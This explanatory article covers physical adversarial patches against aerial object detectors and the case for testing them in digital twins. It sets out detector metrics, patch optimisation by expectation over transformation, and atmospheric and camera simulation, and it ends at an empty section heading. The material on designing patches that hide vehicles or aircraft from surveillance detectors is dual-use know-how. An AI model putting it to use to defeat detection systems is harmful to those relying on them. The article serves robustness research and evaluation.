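# Digital twins for testing adversarial attacks and defences in aerial detection

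## Aerial detectors and physical adversarial attacks

Aerial detection is the task of locating and classifying objects on the ground in images taken from a drone, aircraft or satellite. Detecting drones in the sky is a different task. Uses of aerial detection include traffic monitoring, mapping, agriculture and military surveillance. Aircraft and satellites collect more imagery than people can inspect, so neural networks called detectors do much of the searching.

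A specially designed pattern, printed on a sheet and laid on the roof of a car, can make an aerial detector miss the car. Testing how serious this problem is outdoors requires aircraft, permits and vehicles, and the weather is never quite the same from one trial to the next. Some researchers therefore propose running the trials in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the scene.

### From an image to boxes and scores

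A detector takes a grid of pixel values and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("car", "bus") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) divides the detector's network into a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers marking where edges, textures and larger shapes occur. The neck combines maps of different resolutions so that the detector can find both a lorry and a motorcycle in the same frame. The head converts the combined maps into boxes and scores.

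One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, locate and classify objects in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify and refine them. A newer group uses transformers, which relate distant parts of the image to one another but need more memory. Ye and Kyrkou still regard the YOLO type as the practical choice on board a drone, where battery power is limited.

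The raw output usually holds several overlapping boxes for one car. Software keeps the highest-scoring box of each cluster and drops every box whose score falls below a threshold, often 0.5. With that threshold, an attack can hide a car by lowering its score from 0.60 to 0.45, even though the network still responds to the car. Some detectors, including the older YOLOv3 used in several patch studies, also compute an objectness score, which rates whether a box contains any object.

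To judge a box, an evaluator compares it with a reference box, the ground truth. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\mathrm{area}(B_p \cap B_{gt})}{\mathrm{area}(B_p \cup B_{gt})}$$

Here $B_p$ is the predicted box and $B_{gt}$ the true one. Suppose a car's true box is 40 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6, and the prediction counts as a correct detection at the common threshold of 0.5. If the car is only 20 pixels square, the same 10-pixel error leaves an overlap of 200 pixels out of 600. The IoU falls to 0.33, and the prediction counts as a false alarm and the car as missed.

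Mean average precision (mAP) condenses a whole test set into one number. The standard procedure, which *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) sets out, ranks all the boxes of one class from most to least confident and works down the list. Precision is the share of the boxes so far that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects found so far. Take a test set with four cars, for which a detector returns five boxes:

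| Box | Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The precision plotted at each recall level is usually the highest reached at that level or beyond. The curve is therefore at 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, at 0.75 from there to a recall of 0.75, and at zero after that, because the detector never found the fourth car. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. If the same detector scores 0.51 on lorries, its mAP over the two classes is 0.60.

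mAP@0.5 counts detections as matches at an IoU of 0.5 or higher. The stricter mAP@0.5:0.95 averages the result over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists it as the main score for COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs.

A detector's score depends heavily on the standard and the test set. Ye and Kyrkou ran a medium-sized YOLO26 model on VisDrone, a set of drone images from 14 Chinese cities, and obtained 47.8% by the looser standard and 29.4% by the stricter one. On top-down road images from Cyprus, the same architecture reached 95.7% by the looser standard. The classes explain part of the gap, because the Cypriot set has only cars, buses and lorries, while VisDrone also includes bicycles, on which the model scored 21.3%, compared with 84.3% for cars. An attack can do little further damage to a detector that already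 misses many objects in clean images, so a report of an attack should include the clean score.

### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, trace the idea to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that noise too faint for a person to notice could mislead a neural network. In symbols, an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ has an adversarial version $x_{adv}$ if

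$$f(x_{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{while} \quad \lVert x - x_{adv} \rVert \leq \epsilon$$

where $f$ is the model and $\epsilon$ a small limit on the total change.

This definition suits faint noise spread over a whole image but fits an adversarial patch less well. A patch is limited to a small area, but it can change the pixels there as strongly as a printer or screen allows, and it is usually easy to see.

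In *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) applied adversarial patches to overhead images to hide parked aircraft. Their smallest single patch was a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the box around the plane, or about 1% of its area. A camouflage net has to cover the plane and fool a person, but a patch only has to make the software miss the plane, because an analyst who relies on automatic detection never sees the images in which the software found nothing.

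An attacker can change the scene before the camera records it or edit the image afterwards. Editing the image, known as a digital attack, requires access to it somewhere between the camera and the detector. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, consider digital attacks mainly useful for producing training examples that make detectors more robust. A physical attack puts something into the scene, such as a printed sheet. It needs no access to the aircraft or its computers, but the attacker cannot control what happens between the sheet and the detector.

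Researchers often test physical attacks with digital composites, pasting the patch into an existing photograph and running the detector on the result. Adhikari and colleagues used only this method and never printed a patch. Most of the published evidence on patches in aerial images is digital, according to *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026). A composite tests only part of the physical claim behind such work, which is that a person could fix the patch to a vehicle and the detector would then fail.

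### The chain from scene to detector

Chen and Chu write the physical case as a chain. The objects on the ground are $x_1, \dots, x_m$. A sensor $R$ turns them into an image $I = R(x_1, \dots, x_m)$, and the detector returns $f(I)$. The attacker adds or alters one object, $x_{adv}$, and succeeds if

$$f(R(x_1, \dots, x_m, x_{adv}))$$

is wrong. Most of what separates a physical attack from a digital one sits inside $R$: the light on the patch, the air above it, the lens, the exposure, the number of pixels. Printing comes before it, since no printer can reproduce every colour a screen can show. Rescaling often comes after it. Ye and Kyrkou shrank every image to 640 × 640 pixels before detection. In a frame 3,840 pixels wide, that step reduces a car 60 pixels long to 10.

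$R$ also depends on the sensor type. Visible-light cameras record reflected light, so attacks on them alter colour, texture and brightness. Infrared sensors record the heat radiation that objects emit or reflect, so an attack must change an object's thermal pattern. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes it collects along the flight path, so an attack must change how surfaces scatter those pulses.

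Most of these studies give the attacker white-box access, which means full knowledge of the detector's architecture, parameters and loss function (the quantity that training minimises). This assumption is generous, but Du and colleagues defend it because many detectors come from open-source code and because testing the worst case lets a defender see the most damage an attacker could do. With white-box access, a program can calculate how a small change in each pixel of the patch would affect the detector's confidence, then adjust the patch step by step to lower that confidence without changing the detector.

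An attacker without such access can design the patch against one model and hope for model transfer, meaning that the patch also works on another model. Shrestha and colleagues designed their main patches against two models and tested them on nine others.

A pattern tuned to a single photograph has no reason to work on the next one, where the car has turned or a cloud has passed. Expectation over transformation, a method that Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced, deals with this by optimising the average over many random views:

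$$\delta^{\star} = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[ L(f(t(x, \delta))) \big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $x$ an image of a scene, and $t$ a random transformation that places the patch in the image and varies its size, rotation, brightness and noise. $L$ measures how confidently the detector still finds the objects the attacker wants to hide. At each step the program draws a few images and transformations, and over many steps these draws approximate the average. Designers commonly add terms that favour printable colours and smooth patterns.

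When designers choose the range of $t$, they are predicting the conditions in the field. Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patches through all 360 degrees, because an overhead image has no fixed "up", and the optimisation produced mostly circular patterns. Du and colleagues allowed only 20 degrees of rotation either way. Shrestha and colleagues optimised on views within 8 degrees of vertical. A patch is not guaranteed to work outside the range its designers sampled.

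### The view from above

Detectors designed for ordinary photographs do worse on overhead ones even without an attack. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that, compared with ground-level photographs, performance dropped by 50% for one standard detector on VisDrone and by 30% for another on a set of tiny human figures. Both detectors are older models, but the causes of these drops remain.

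Size is the most obvious difference. Under COCO's scoring rules, an object is small if it covers fewer than 32 × 32 (1,024) pixels. In the simulated city that Shrestha and colleagues used, the median target vehicle covered 5,455 visible pixels from 20 metres up and 694 from 60 metres, so the same car goes from medium to small within the ordinary working range of a small drone. This nearly eightfold drop is close to the ninefold drop expected from tripling the distance, since the pixel count shrinks with the square of the distance.

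Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. As it increases, a car and its adversarial patch both span fewer pixels. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a patch two metres wide spans about 36 pixels, however finely it is printed. Detail finer than a pixel is lost before the image reaches the detector, so an attack cannot depend on it.

Viewing a flat sheet on a car's roof at an angle further reduces its apparent area. The nadir angle is the angle between the camera's line of sight and straight down. At 0 degrees the sheet shows its full area, but at 70 degrees it shows only 0.34 of that, the cosine of the angle, while the sides of the car come into view. Distance and angle change from frame to frame as a drone climbs, descends and turns.

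Light from the ground also travels a long way to reach the camera, and haze, fog or rain along the path reduces contrast. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, identify these long atmospheric paths as a difference from ground-level photography. Bad weather is hard to study even for detection without attacks because, as Ye and Kyrkou point out, most public datasets were collected in good conditions.

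Overhead scenes can also be crowded. Du and colleagues designed one type of patch as strips on the ground around a car, but could not use it in a full car park because the strips would have covered the neighbouring cars.

### The steps of a physical trial

Du and colleagues' trial shows what the work involves. They first photographed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They used these photographs to optimise the patches, then printed the patches on coated paper, at 1,189 × 841 millimetres for the roof patch, and fixed them on or around three of their own cars. They filmed the cars with and without patches at 25 frames per second, ran the detector on every frame, and tracked each car through the video. They then divided each car's mean objectness score with the patch by its mean score without it.

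The number of frames can overstate the effective sample size. The street footage with patches came to 4,699 frames, but that is roughly three minutes of video of the same few cars, and successive frames are nearly identical. Shrestha and colleagues face the same problem with repeated views of parked vehicles, so they calculate their margins of error from the number of vehicles rather than the number of images.

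A trial also needs a comparison object. Any sheet of paper on a car's roof hides part of the car, so a drop in the detection score may come partly from the covering rather than the pattern. Adhikari and colleagues put patches of random noise on the same planes as a baseline. Du and colleagues did the same in their digital tests but used only optimised patches in the field.

Keeping everything else equal is harder still. In a composite, the clean and attacked images come from the same photograph. Outdoors, as Woo and Lee explain, the viewpoint, light, vehicle position and camera motion all shift a little between the two recordings, so the experimenter has to compare averages over different frames. A change in sunlight between the recordings would then affect the comparison. Chen and Chu add that such conditions are difficult to describe fully, which makes the trial hard for others to repeat.

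Practical constraints limit how many conditions a team can test. Du and colleagues say they did not try every combination of patch, light and movement because of the weather, staff availability and the need for civil aviation approval.

Some of this is easier to control at a smaller scale. Shrestha and colleagues put printed patches on die-cast model vehicles and photographed each one with and without its patch, seconds apart and from the same camera position, so that light and exposure matched within each pair. Even at this scale, they could not calculate the camera's position from a printed frame of markers as planned, because the frame was assembled incorrectly. Its width was 0.55 of its height when the two should have been equal. They instead worked out the distance afterwards from the known length of the model cars.

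## What a digital twin is and the argument for testing in one

An experimenter can render the same simulated car with and without an adversarial patch while keeping the sun, camera and car in the same positions. Any 3D rendering program can do this. Whether the result holds for a real car park depends partly on how the program is connected to that car park, and "digital twin" properly refers to one kind of connection.

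### Models, shadows and twins

*On Digital Twins in Defence* (Giberna, Voos and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a digital twin to 2003, when Michael Grieves described a virtual equivalent of a physical product in a course at the University of Michigan. Grieves later credited the name to John Vickers of NASA. The term's meaning loosened as other fields took it up. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the manufacturing literature and sorted it into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins by how closely the virtual object was integrated with the real one. It found little work on full twins and more on models and shadows.

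*Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains the three classes by the direction in which data flows automatically:

| Class | Real to virtual | Virtual to real | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand or not at all | By hand or not at all | A computer-aided design of a car |
| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand or not at all | A dashboard that shows a car's speed and mileage |
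| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic | A model of a wind farm that also adjusts the turbines |

A digital model of a car park could be a 3D scene built from last year's survey. If a fixed camera kept sending the positions of the parked cars to that scene, the scene would become a digital shadow. It would become a digital twin if it also acted on the real system, for example by directing a drone to a new viewpoint.

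The US National Academies' definition is less strict about automation and more specific about purpose. Willcox, Chung and colleagues presented it on behalf of an expert committee in *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2023). As the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) sets out, a digital twin must imitate the structure, context and behaviour of a system, change as data arrives from that system, make predictions that go beyond the data, and inform decisions. The committee calls the two-way interaction between the twin and the system "central to the digital twin" and concludes that a twin is "more than just simulation and modeling".

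Under this definition, people may carry the information in either direction, and the loop may be slow. One of the committee's examples is a model of an aircraft engine that engineers update after each flight and use to plan maintenance. *Digital Twin-based Control Co-Design of Full Vehicle Active Suspensions* (2025) also accepts twins in which human decision-makers close the loop. The information returned from the model may change the sensors rather than the object they observe. A model of a car park would therefore qualify if flight data corrected it and its predictions determined where the drone flew next.

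The National Academies' definition suits flight trials better than the one requiring an automatic link, because the trials don't need software to control a car park in real time. A permanent link may also be impossible. Giberna and colleagues note that military users sometimes deliberately limit communications, for instance to avoid detection.

### Testing in a twin and attacking a twin

A digital twin can be the setting for a test or the target of an attack. Patterson, Parmar and colleagues (2022), in *A White-Box Adversarial Attack Against a Digital Twin*, studied a twin as the target. Their twin was a neural network trained on readings from a vehicle's engine, transmission, fuel system and brakes. It flagged abnormal behaviour using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the usual pattern, taking into account how the readings normally vary together.

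Patterson and colleagues added random noise to three of the 15 sensor channels, including fuel rate and accelerator pedal position. The distance rose from 5.79 to 9.72, and the classification changed from "normal" to "anomaly". Despite the paper's title, random noise requires no white-box knowledge of the network, and the team left attacks that use such knowledge for later work. They conclude that an attacker could make a real fault look normal, but their example shows the reverse, a false alarm on normal data.

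Research on the security of digital twins does not show whether a patch on a car roof would fool a drone. It is relevant to such a test if someone could tamper with the virtual scene the test relies on. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) covers tampering with reconstructed 3D scenes, including vehicles seen from above, so a test team has reason to check where its scene files came from.

### Chen and Chu's proposal

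Chen and Chu end their 2024 review of attacks on aerial detection with two plans for future research. One is to fly aircraft with different sensors over real targets and collect data from many angles and distances. In the other, which takes up two sentences, they "are wondering whether there is a digital twin solution". They would recreate the natural conditions, the detection mechanism, the effect of the attack and other elements in a virtual environment to make experiments more convenient, cheaper and more efficient. They do not build a twin or specify a simulator or a way to check its accuracy.

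The effect of an attack should be an output of the simulation. If a programmer specifies that a patch lowers the detector's confidence by 30%, the simulation can only return that 30%. To test the patch, the programmer has to describe it as a surface with certain colours and reflective properties, render it through the simulated sensor, and run the detector on the result.

The detector does not need a virtual copy, because the same network can process rendered images. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), which is about helping aircraft see and avoid one another, also uses real hardware. It sends the rendered images to the processors that the aircraft carries, so the processors' delays and limits affect the result.

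Chen and Chu's two sentences do not require data from a real site to update the virtual one, so an ordinary simulator would fit their description. Chen and Chu also do not connect the twin to their planned flights, although those flights could supply the data a twin needs.

### The argument for virtual trials

Chen and Chu do not spell out a full argument, but the case for virtual trials rests on four premises:

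1. Physical trials are costly.
2. Experimenters cannot match outdoor conditions from one recording to the next.
3. A virtual scene can reproduce the factors that decide an attack's effect.
4. If it does, results from the virtual scene are informative about physical trials.

There is good support for the claim that physical trials are expensive, laborious and sometimes unsafe. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that simulation lets a team study extreme weather or a collision without paying for it or endangering anyone. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) adds that photographing the same patch along many camera paths is laborious and, around moving traffic, often unsafe.

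A twin also costs money, however. Someone has to build the scene, model the sensor and collect data at the site. The National Academies treat access to physical data as essential for creating a twin, and they warn that later changes to the real system can require new validation or even a rebuilt model. Most of these costs arise before the first useful result. Let $F$ be the cost of building the twin, $k$ the number of conditions flown to calibrate it, $c_p$ the cost of flying one condition and $c_s$ the cost of simulating one. For $n$ conditions, the twin is cheaper than flying them all if

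$$n > \frac{F + k\,c_p}{c_p - c_s}$$

Suppose that building the twin costs as much as flying 40 conditions, calibrating it costs as much as flying another 10, and simulating a condition costs a hundredth as much as flying it. The twin is then cheaper for 51 or more conditions. A team that needs to test only ten conditions in one car park would spend less by flying them.

Studies of patches can easily exceed 51 conditions. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that combines 10 pairs of scenes and objects, 9 weather conditions, 5 camera paths, 4 methods of designing the attack and 3 detectors. The resulting 5,400 configurations are far more than anyone could test outdoors. Even in software, they ran a sample of 100, which is enough to estimate the average effect of each factor but not how the factors interact.

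According to Shrestha and colleagues, Lian and colleagues argue that uncontrolled outdoor conditions undermine comparisons both within a trial and between published attacks, because each team worked under different conditions. A simulator removes this problem by letting researchers match conditions across tests. Phute and colleagues could check all 100 of their sampled configurations without the attack, and the detector missed the object in 14 of them. Without that check, they might have credited those misses to the attack.

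An outdoor team can also make a fair comparison without exact matching, by putting the patch on and taking it off many times in random order, so that changes in sunlight affect images with and without the patch about equally. This takes more flights, so the matching problem becomes partly one of cost. Exact matching also doesn't make a simulation more realistic. If the simulated sun is too weak in both images, the comparison is fair but may still give the wrong answer for a real afternoon.

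A digital twin can support a useful test without providing all the information that access to the physical object would. The National Academies ask that a model be fit for purpose, meaning that its detail should suit the decision it supports. According to the survey *Advancing Security with Digital Twins* (2025), a virtual twin can provide the same information as access to the physical object, but this claim is too strong.

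How much detail a digital twin needs depends on its purpose. The terrain model in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025) helps small drones keep a suitable height above the ground. It combines satellite images with elevation data on a grid of 1 to 10 metres. The roof patch in Du and colleagues' trial was about 1.2 metres long, so a model with this spacing could not represent the patch or the roof under it.

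It is hard to judge by eye whether a digital twin is realistic enough for testing adversarial patches. Yuan and Zhang warn that small changes in a patch's colour, opacity or edges can alter a model's output even when the image looks plausible to a person. Jiang and colleagues report that simulators typically use generic sensor noise, which often doesn't match that of real drone hardware, and that a single simulator often reproduces light reflections poorly.

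Yuan and Zhang's experiment provides the best evidence for this premise. They reconstructed real scenes from photographs, embedded patches in the reconstructions and calibrated the results with matching real pictures. Across seven scenes, the attack success rates showed 99.30% agreement with those from physical captures, compared with 93.54% for patches pasted into flat images. This shows that a virtual scene can reproduce the factors that matter in at least some settings. However, the scenes were mostly static, and the study did not concern aerial detection.

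Even the pasted patches agreed well with reality on average. But seen from close by and at a steep angle, they often appeared to succeed, while the physical patches almost never did. This suggests that high overall agreement is not enough to justify trusting a simulation in every condition.

The evidence is less clear for views from above. Shrestha and colleagues tested printed patches after a large simulated study and detected no physical transfer. But their physical test could only rule out success rates above 0.133, and the rate in simulation was 0.121. The result is therefore compatible with both an accurate simulation and a patch that has no effect outside simulation.

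A simulation can be useful without predicting an exact rate. If it ranks ten patches in roughly the right order, a team can fly the best two and skip the rest. *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025) describes a virtual copy of AERPAW, a testbed for radio experiments with drones. All experimenters must develop their experiments in the copy before they can move the software to the real testbed. The copy runs the testbed's real software and simulates the drone frames, the radios and the signals between them. It saves experimenters much of the work with physical drones but does not replace the testbed.

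### The circularity objection

A digital twin has to reproduce the factors that decide whether an attack works, so the team building it must know what those factors are. The obvious way to find out is to vary them in physical trials, but the twin was supposed to replace those trials.

If a simulator leaves out the glare from a patch printed on coated paper, no change to its settings will show the team that glare matters. To find that out, they have to test the printed patch in sunlight. Jiang and colleagues had a comparable experience with a drone that lands by looking for a printed marker. The system had already gone through simulation, hardware tests and indoor flights, but after flying it outdoors they had to adjust the marker detection to cope with rapid changes in light.

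Some of the necessary knowledge can be gained without flights. The number of pixels on a car follows from geometry, and a camera's lens and noise can be measured in a laboratory. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could reproduce, then restricted their patches to those colours. Such measurements establish what reaches the camera, but not which of the remaining differences between the twin and reality would change the detector's output.

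The main reply to the objection is that a few physical trials can calibrate many simulated ones. For a condition $c$, such as a certain height, angle and weather, write

$$p(c) = s(c) + e(c)$$

where $p$ is the physical success rate, $s$ the simulated rate and $e$ the error of the simulation. The team flies a handful of conditions, measures $e$ in each, and uses these values to correct or qualify the predictions for the conditions it did not fly.

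This reply depends on the error changing little, or in a regular way, between the conditions flown and those simulated. If a team has measured the error at 20 and 60 metres in sunshine, an estimate for 40 metres in sunshine is reasonable. An estimate for 60 metres in haze is much less reasonable, because the simulated haze may add errors that the team has not measured in flight.

The reply also depends on an error measured with one patch and one detector applying to others. This is doubtful when a program optimises the patch inside the simulator, because the program keeps any pattern that lowers the detector's score, including one that works only because of a rendering flaw. A calibration patch designed elsewhere might never expose that flaw.

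Finally, the flights have to provide enough data to measure the simulation's error. If a patch hides five of ten independent cars, the estimated success rate is 0.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, so a simulation that predicts either 0.3 or 0.7 would pass.

The objection therefore limits the saving but does not defeat the proposal. Calibration makes it reasonable to simulate many conditions close to those already flown. For a new kind of weather, sensor or patch, the team has to fly again.

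### Which systems are digital twins?

The two definitions agree on the simplest cases and differ on the one closest to Chen and Chu's idea:

| Case | Data from the real site | By automatic data flow | By the National Academies' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic simulated city | None | Simulator only | Not a twin |
| Reconstruction of a real site | Once, during construction | Digital model | Not a twin |
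| Model updated after each flight | After every flight | Model if people transfer the data, shadow if the transfer is automatic | Twin, if its predictions also inform decisions |

A simulated generic city is not a digital twin, because it has no real counterpart. The simulated city of Shrestha and colleagues and the simulator of Phute and colleagues both fall into this category. They are still useful for controlled comparisons.

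A reconstructed scene has a real counterpart. Yuan and Zhang call theirs a "scene-specific digital twin", and the ViSafe team uses the same term for its model of a flight-test site, which draws on satellite images, terrain maps and OpenStreetMap. The real site supplied data for each model, but neither team describes a continuing exchange between the two, so both are digital models rather than digital twins. The ViSafe scene is only partly a copy of its site, because software generated the trees and sky.

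In the third case, a team corrects its virtual car park after every flight. This closes the loop in the National Academies' sense if the team then uses the new predictions to choose the next height or patch. If the corrected model only produces a better picture of the last flight, the return path from the model to the physical tests is missing.

Authors often use the term more loosely. *A Digital Twin Framework for Traffic-Aware UAV Pavement Monitoring in Open-Traffic Conditions* (2026) applies it to a "simulation-based operational replica" of road inspection by drone, whose states update inside the simulation. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) describes its model as a shadow, because security concerns make it very unlikely that the model could control the real system, but keeps the word "twin".

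Russell Bernal and colleagues use the term more carefully, calling their terrain model a digital shadow because data flows only from the world to the model. They reserve "true Digital Twin" for the wider system around it, in which real drones send live data to virtual counterparts and operators send commands back. If this exchange works as they describe, the wider system meets either definition of a digital twin, but its purpose is to plan and monitor missions.

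A more recent system completes the loop only in software. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) describes guidance for the Phoenix, a vertical-takeoff drone that has to navigate without satellite positioning. In one test with a simulated aircraft, the program ran 4,455 cycles and used 1,526 feedback items to make limited corrections for disturbances. It did not correct the drone's position. All 4,455 data packets passed 14 checks of timing, identity and consistency, but the paper notes that this does not establish physical correctness.

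A short search of publications from 2025 and 2026 found no system for adversarial testing in aerial detection that exchanges data in both directions with a real site. Jiang and colleagues, writing in 2025 about drone testing in general, still listed digital twins as a future trend.

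## Simulating the scene, the atmosphere and the camera

A virtual trial of a patch has to simulate what happens to light between the sun and the image file. Sunlight and skylight fall on the patch, which reflects some of it towards the camera. The air removes some of the reflected light and adds some of its own. The camera then blurs what arrives, divides it into pixels, adds noise and compresses the result. Any of these steps can weaken the patch's pattern or shift its colours, and simulators differ in which steps they calculate.

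### From the sun to the lens

A camera responds to radiance, which measures how much light travels in a given direction from each unit of area. For a matte surface, the radiance that reaches the sensor at wavelength $\lambda$ is approximately

$$L(\lambda) = \tau(\lambda)\,\frac{\rho(\lambda)}{\pi}\Big[V E_{sun}(\lambda)\cos\theta_s + F E_{sky}(\lambda)\Big] + L_{path}(\lambda)$$

The square brackets contain the light that falls on the surface. $E_{sun}$ is direct sunlight, and $\theta_s$ is the angle between the sun and the perpendicular to the surface. $V$ is 1 in full sun and 0 in full shadow. $E_{sky}$ is the light from the rest of the sky, and $F$ is the fraction of the sky that buildings and trees leave open. The surface reflects a share $\rho$ of this light, and the air transmits a share $\tau$ of the reflected light. $L_{path}$ is light that the air scatters into the camera without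 it touching the surface.

Suppose a patch in full sun has light squares that reflect 60% of the light and dark squares that reflect 10%. On a scale where a perfectly white surface in full sun has a brightness of 1, the squares have brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.1. Their contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 0.71. Haze that transmits 80% of the light and adds 0.1 of its own changes the brightnesses to 0.58 and 0.18, and the contrast falls to 0.53. If a building then blocks the direct sun and leaves a fifth of the light, the contrast in the same haze falls to 0.26.

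The fraction of light that the air transmits is commonly approximated as $\tau = e^{-3.9\,d/v}$, where $d$ is the distance to the camera and $v$ is the visibility. With a visibility of 20 kilometres, the air below a drone at 60 metres transmits about 99% of the light. In fog with a visibility of 1 kilometre, it transmits 79%. If the drone's camera points 70 degrees from vertical, the light travels 175 metres through the fog and only half of it arrives. A simulator that ignores the air is therefore nearly right for a low-flying drone on a clear day but badly wrong in fog. For satellite images, the air matters even in good weather because the light crosses the whole atmosphere.

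The equation applies separately at each wavelength, but an ordinary renderer uses only three values, for red, green and blue. Two surfaces can share those three values and still reflect different spectra. A printed red that matches a car's paint in sunlight may therefore look different from it in shade, or through a camera with different colour filters.

Coated paper and car paint reflect more light in some directions than in others, so glare can wash out a pattern from one viewpoint but not from another. To reproduce this, a renderer replaces the matte-surface term $\rho/\pi$ with a bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF), which gives the reflected share for every pair of incoming and outgoing directions.

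### From the lens to the image file

A real lens blurs each point into a small spot and slightly bends straight lines, especially near the edges of the frame. Each pixel then averages the light that falls on it.

If the drone moves while the shutter is open, the image smears by $ut/g$ pixels, where $u$ is the drone's speed, $t$ the exposure time and $g$ the ground sample distance. At 10 metres per second and an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the drone travels 10 centimetres. This smears the image by 3.6 pixels if each pixel covers 2.8 centimetres of ground, but by only 1.2 pixels if each covers 8.4 centimetres. Forward motion therefore causes the most blur in low flight, where a patch's details would otherwise be most visible.

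Image noise comes partly from the random arrival of photons. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, from one exposure to the next. A pixel in deep shadow that collects 100 photons on average varies by about 10%. The sensor's electronics add more noise, and the camera then rounds each reading to a whole number.

Most colour cameras record only red, green or blue at each pixel and fill in the other two values from neighbouring pixels. Software then adjusts the white balance, contrast and sharpness, and the camera usually compresses the image, which discards fine detail. The common JPEG format works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and often stores colour at half the resolution of brightness. A patch 24 pixels wide then spans only three brightness blocks and 12 colour samples.

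Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) point out that many simulated images leave out these camera steps or treat them superficially. There is some evidence that this affects detectors. In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Deep Vision for Real and Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) narrowed the gap between synthetic and real images for object detection in city driving by adding colour fringing, blur, exposure changes, noise and colour shifts to synthetic training images. However, this result is about training a detector, and a patch may be more or less sensitive to the same effects.

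### Game engines and physics-based tools

Computer graphics and remote sensing each have their own models of how light travels. *Unifying radiative transfer models in computer graphics and remote sensing, Part I* (Salesin, Knobelspiesse and colleagues, 2024) surveys both sets. Most drone simulators come from computer graphics. AirSim, which Microsoft released in 2017, is an add-on to Unreal Engine, a program for building video games. Unreal Engine draws the scene, and AirSim supplies the drone, its sensors and the commands that control them.

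The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) has developed the Digital Imaging and Remote Sensing Image Generation (DIRSIG) software since the mid-1980s. According to RIT's *DIRSIG Overview*, it traces tens to hundreds of light paths for each pixel, calculates every wavelength separately and works in physical units. MODTRAN, an established atmospheric model, supplies the direct sunlight, skylight, transmission and scattered light in the radiance equation.

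| Step | Unreal Engine with AirSim | DIRSIG |
|---|---|---|
| Surface colour | Red, green and blue values | A reflectance for each wavelength |
| Light from the sky and nearby surfaces | Fast approximations | Traced light paths |
| Air | Fog as an adjustable visual effect | Absorption and scattering from MODTRAN |
| Lens | Sharp and undistorted by default | Optional distortion |
| Motion during exposure | Off by default | Simulated shutter and exposure time |
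| Noise | Off by default, added as a visual effect | Photon and electronic noise |
| Colour reconstruction | Not needed, as every pixel has all three colours | Left to the user |

The defaults matter because users often keep them. According to AirSim's documentation, motion blur is set to zero by default to avoid flaws in the reference images. This helps users who need exact object outlines, but it removes an effect that could weaken a patch. If a user switches noise on, AirSim blends random blobs and lines into the finished picture. The settings control how coarse, dense and strong these are, but none sets a photon count, so noise that is realistic in sunlight will not automatically be realistic in shadow.

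Simulating the physics in more detail does not guarantee a better test. RIT lists several weaknesses in DIRSIG, including a fairly basic sensor model and an atmosphere that varies with height but not horizontally. Experiments designed to validate DIRSIG are expensive, so most checks use existing data or compare DIRSIG with other models. In one comparison of simulated light in plant canopies, DIRSIG's results were close to the average of the other models. This agreement makes a programming error less likely, but the comparison would not reveal a mistake shared by all the models.

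The choice between the two kinds of tool depends on the trial. For a drone flying below 60 metres in clear air, the atmosphere has little effect on the image, and a game engine with a realistic camera added may be enough. The wavelength-by-wavelength calculation is much more useful for satellite images, haze or unusual materials.

### GeoPatchCity

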